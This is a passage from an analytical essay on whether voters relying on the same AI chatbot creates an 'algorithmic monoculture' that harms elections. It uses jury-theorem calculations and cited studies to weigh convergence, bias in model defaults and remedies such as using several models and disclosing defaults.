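Computer scientists call reliance on one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person, using either their own recruiter or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm even though both would hire better people on average if they both used their own recruiters. With a shared ranking, the second firm to hire gets the runner-up on a list that may be wrong, whereas an independent ranking would give it another chance to spot a better candidate.

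Voters face a similar conflict, since consulting the chatbot makes each voter more accurate but the majority's decision less accurate. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the dangers are exaggerated, although Raghavan co-wrote the earlier paper. One of their replies, that human errors are correlated too, applies equally to elections. Recruiters, for example, generally overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents.

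Their argument from market forces applies much less well to elections. A firm can profit from hiring good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooked, so firms have a reason to seek independent information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. A voter has less reason to do independent research, because it takes up an evening and one vote almost never changes the result. Voters can also all back the same candidate, whereas firms can't all hire the same person.

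Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm can combine the information from many algorithms. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm chose slightly better people than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Similarly, agreement does not in itself make a group of voters less accurate, though the group can become less accurate if it loses the separate information its members held. If the 101 independent voters pooled their judgements before the vote and all adopted the majority view, they would agree completely and still be right 98% of the time.

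### The case for convergence

Convergence could improve decisions when voters start out misinformed. Suppose a widespread false belief leaves each voter with only a 45% chance of being right. The majority of 101 such voters would then be right just 16% of the time. If 30% of them followed a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the figure would rise to 79%. A source is most valuable on the questions the public gets wrong, provided that its answers follow expert evidence.

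Agreement on facts would also make political argument more productive, because voters who accept the same figures for rents or immigration can argue about what to do rather than whether the figures are genuine. Candidates would gain less from false claims.

If chatbots nudge voters towards the centre, as they did in the Financial Times simulation, compromise might be easier after an election. But moderate opinions are not necessarily more accurate. If a policy has failed badly, the evidence may support abolishing it. A voter who favoured abolition and then moved halfway towards keeping the policy would be moving away from that evidence.

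Voters' views can converge because they learn more, as can happen in deliberation. When people with different information discuss a question, each hears the others' evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as less diversity between people and more within each person. A chatbot could have the same effect if it showed voters good arguments they had not seen. If voters instead stopped reading anything else, both kinds of diversity would fall.

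### The case against

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) accepts that convergence may look desirable in a polarised world but warns that it could stifle dissent and minority perspectives. A position held by 5% of voters can disappear as views converge, even if the average opinion stays the same. Some minority positions deserve to disappear, but women's suffrage was once a minority position too, and its supporters needed people to hear their argument before they could persuade them.

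A company that sets a widely used model's defaults would also gain power, because it decides which sources the model prioritises, which considerations come first and when the model declines to answer. Hewitt and colleagues note that people on the left and the right both fear that such influence will favour the other side. In a race split 50.5% to 49.5%, with 8% of voters using the same chatbot, the result would change if about one in eight of the users who favoured the leader switched to the other candidate. That would be a large effect for ordinary conversations, and the chatbot in Semra Sevi's experiments with young Americans hardly changed voting intentions. But a company could produce a smaller shift across millions of conversations at almost no extra cost, perhaps without intending to.

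Defaults can also affect people who never use a chatbot. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a social network in which an AI system alters the opinions people express to one another. In the model, the direction of the system's bias influences where the whole network's opinion settles.

Hedden and Raghavan find the most compelling objection to monoculture to be that it leads to too little testing of alternatives. In their example, many people choose in turn between two options of unknown quality, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start and everyone sees the same record, people may abandon it for good. If separate groups keep their own records, it is more likely that at least one group will persist with the better option. Over a long enough run, the groups identify the better option more often.

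Elections test alternatives in a similar way, because voters learn much about a party from its time in office. In the Dutch tests of 2025, chatbots almost never ranked certain parties first, even for voters whose views matched those parties' positions. If most voters followed such advice, they would have few chances to see how those parties govern. But Hedden and Raghavan also report that a small share of people who have different preferences or are willing to take risks can test enough alternatives for everyone. Electorates usually include many people of both kinds, so this danger seems remote while few people use chatbots to choose a party.

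### Facts and values

The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether a rent cap reduces building is such a question, even if the evidence is uncertain. Whether more security for present tenants justifies fewer homes for future ones is mainly a question of values. An election has to combine millions of answers to both kinds of question.

Voters who agree on the first question can still disagree on the second. If a chatbot moves them all towards one answer to the second question, the election partly records the model's priorities instead of theirs, which no accuracy score can justify. Some philosophers believe that moral questions also have correct answers, in which case the theorem could apply to them too. But there is no agreed set of correct answers that could show a chatbot is right about moral questions 80% of the time.

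Voters can also be mistaken about which party fits their own values. If many of them followed advice from a model that leaned towards one party, as Gemini did towards the AfD in Atkinson and Saproza's study, their errors would not cancel out, even though each voter had supplied their own values.

Facts and values are hard to separate in practice because an answer has to select its facts. Peters and colleagues call models "epistemic gatekeepers" for this reason. A summary of rent control that covers only its effect on construction and another that covers only its effect on evictions could both be accurate, yet they would push readers toward opposite views.

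### What the remedies would change

The voting example gives a rough idea of how much two of the proposed remedies could help. Every chatbot in the table is right 80% of the time.

| Arrangement | Each voter right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot, followed by 30% | 66% | 81% |
| Two chatbots with independent errors, followed by 15% each | 66% | 94% |
| Two chatbots, each wrong in half the cases where the other is | 66% | 89% |
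| One chatbot, followed by 15% | 63% | 92% |

Spreading voters across several models would help most if the models made different mistakes, but current models may be too alike. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's sentence-ranking test, even pairs of models that differed in company, country, size and whether their weights were released agreed 2.6 times as much as two human readers did, though the task was not political.

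Variety might also protect future models from getting worse as they train on AI-generated text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeatedly retrained language models on text they had generated. A single model did best at first, but a group of four, each trained on a different part of the data, predicted real text better on average over ten rounds. The models were very small, so the best number of models could be quite different for commercial systems.

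One voter could instead consult several chatbots. With five independent ones, the majority would be right 94% of the time, but the voter would see them split three to two 26% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that adding advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes such visible disagreement more common. People may not know how to interpret it. In an experiment described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), three AI advisers made participants' judgements more accurate in most cases, but five advisers that split almost evenly did not.

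Answers that set out competing views give voters arguments to judge instead of a conclusion to copy. If this halved the share of voters who follow the chatbot, from 30% to 15%, the majority's accuracy would rise from 81% to 92%. Each voter's accuracy would fall from 66% to 63%, unless the extra arguments also improved their own judgement.

Companies would have to apply this remedy selectively. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish questions with a small, definite set of valid answers from questions with many. A registration deadline is in the first group, so offering competing views on it would only confuse people. On open questions, models can be accurate but cover few of the valid answers. When asked to write about a famous physicist, they named only about 6% of those on Wikipedia's list, and most often Einstein. Asking for alternatives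 produced more variety but left a substantial gap. A chatbot that gave everyone the same two arguments about rent control would narrow the debate, even if it presented both fairly.

Disclosing a model's defaults would mainly help journalists, parties and regulators find political bias and press the company to correct it. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes every decision, and the same could be true of political bias in a dominant chatbot. Disclosure alone would not make voters more independent. In the autocomplete experiments, warning people about the assistant's bias did not reduce its effect.

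Disclosure would have to cover changes to the model as well as its starting point to be useful during a campaign. A company can replace a version weeks before a vote, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in October 2024. Regulators could ask companies to freeze political defaults for the last weeks of a campaign, but a strict freeze would also stop companies from correcting a mistake that millions of voters were seeing.
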